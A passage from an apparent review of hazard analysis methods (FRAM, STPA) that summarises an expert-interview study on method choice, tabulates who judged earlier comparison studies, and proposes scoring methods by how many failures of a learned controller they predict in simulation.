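Engineers may not use a method even if it does better in a trial. In *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021) asked 29 safety experts how they choose methods. They interviewed 11 individually, for one to three hours each, and held two focus groups with the other 18. The experts worked in rail, aviation, oil and gas, or nuclear power, or did research on human error.

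Researchers wanted comprehensive methods that cover the whole system. Practitioners, who carry out analyses for companies, wanted an easy-to-use method with ready-made lists of error types. Accident investigators and safety managers wanted a method that was both comprehensive and practical, with enough structure to guide them. None of the groups thought a perfect method existed.

The focus groups also applied the ideas behind FRAM to a railway example, in which maintenance staff work on a closed line and their safety depends on a signaller, a person in charge of the site and a colleague who gives hand signals to approaching trains. The participants first looked for possible human errors in the usual way. They then read Hollnagel's descriptions of emergence and resonance and looked for ways small variations in timing or precision might combine. People without experience of FRAM could do this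 as well as people with it, and participants valued the detailed recommendations it produced. But some did not understand the underlying concepts, and some described the method as complex and time-consuming.

Thirteen of the 18 people in the focus groups already knew FRAM, and all of those worked on railway safety for a European agency, so the study probably overstates how familiar the method is. Farooqi and colleagues also collected experts' opinions of how useful the methods are. Those opinions may be right, but the researchers did not check whether either approach identified the real dangers of the railway procedure.

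The experts' reasons still matter for learned controllers. The lists of error types that practitioners like were compiled for people, and include slips, lapses and deliberate violations. A comparable list for trained policies would have to include problems such as a reward that favours speed when the cart is late. The consultancy Adelard suggests guidewords based on known weaknesses of AI, which would meet this need more directly than a new theory of accidents would.

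### Who judged the results

In most of these studies the judges had some stake in one of the methods.

| Study | Who ran it | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Memorial University of Newfoundland | The researchers themselves; Smith went on to extend FRAM |
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | University of Stuttgart | The researchers, who also published on STPA with Leveson |
| Sulaman and colleagues | Researchers in Sweden and Austria | The two analysts, with two colleagues checking |
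| Thomas, at the NRC | Co-author of the STPA handbook, with NRC staff | Thomas, with written feedback from the staff |
| Farooqi and colleagues | Birmingham City University and University of Nottingham | The participating experts, who gave opinions |

The comparisons by people with ties to STPA favoured it, while the one by researchers without an obvious stake found little difference. With so few studies, this pattern could easily be chance, and a stake doesn't make a result wrong. The Stuttgart students, for example, had no reason to favour any method. But in every study a person decided what counted as a hazard, which entries matched and which findings mattered, usually knowing which method had produced them.

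A learned controller would allow a better test, because engineers can run it thousands of times. Several teams could each analyse the same controller with a different method and, before any testing, list the situations in which they expect it to fail. The organisers would then run the controller in all the listed situations and in a large random sample of others. Each team's score would be the share of failures it had predicted, with a penalty for listed situations that turned out to be harmless. To score well, a team would need to have listed starting close to the obstacle for the vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained, or wind and its approximate strength for the simulated Crazyflie.

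For the warehouse controller, such a test would assess FRAM fairly only if the organisers first watched the loaders at work and built their habits into the simulator.
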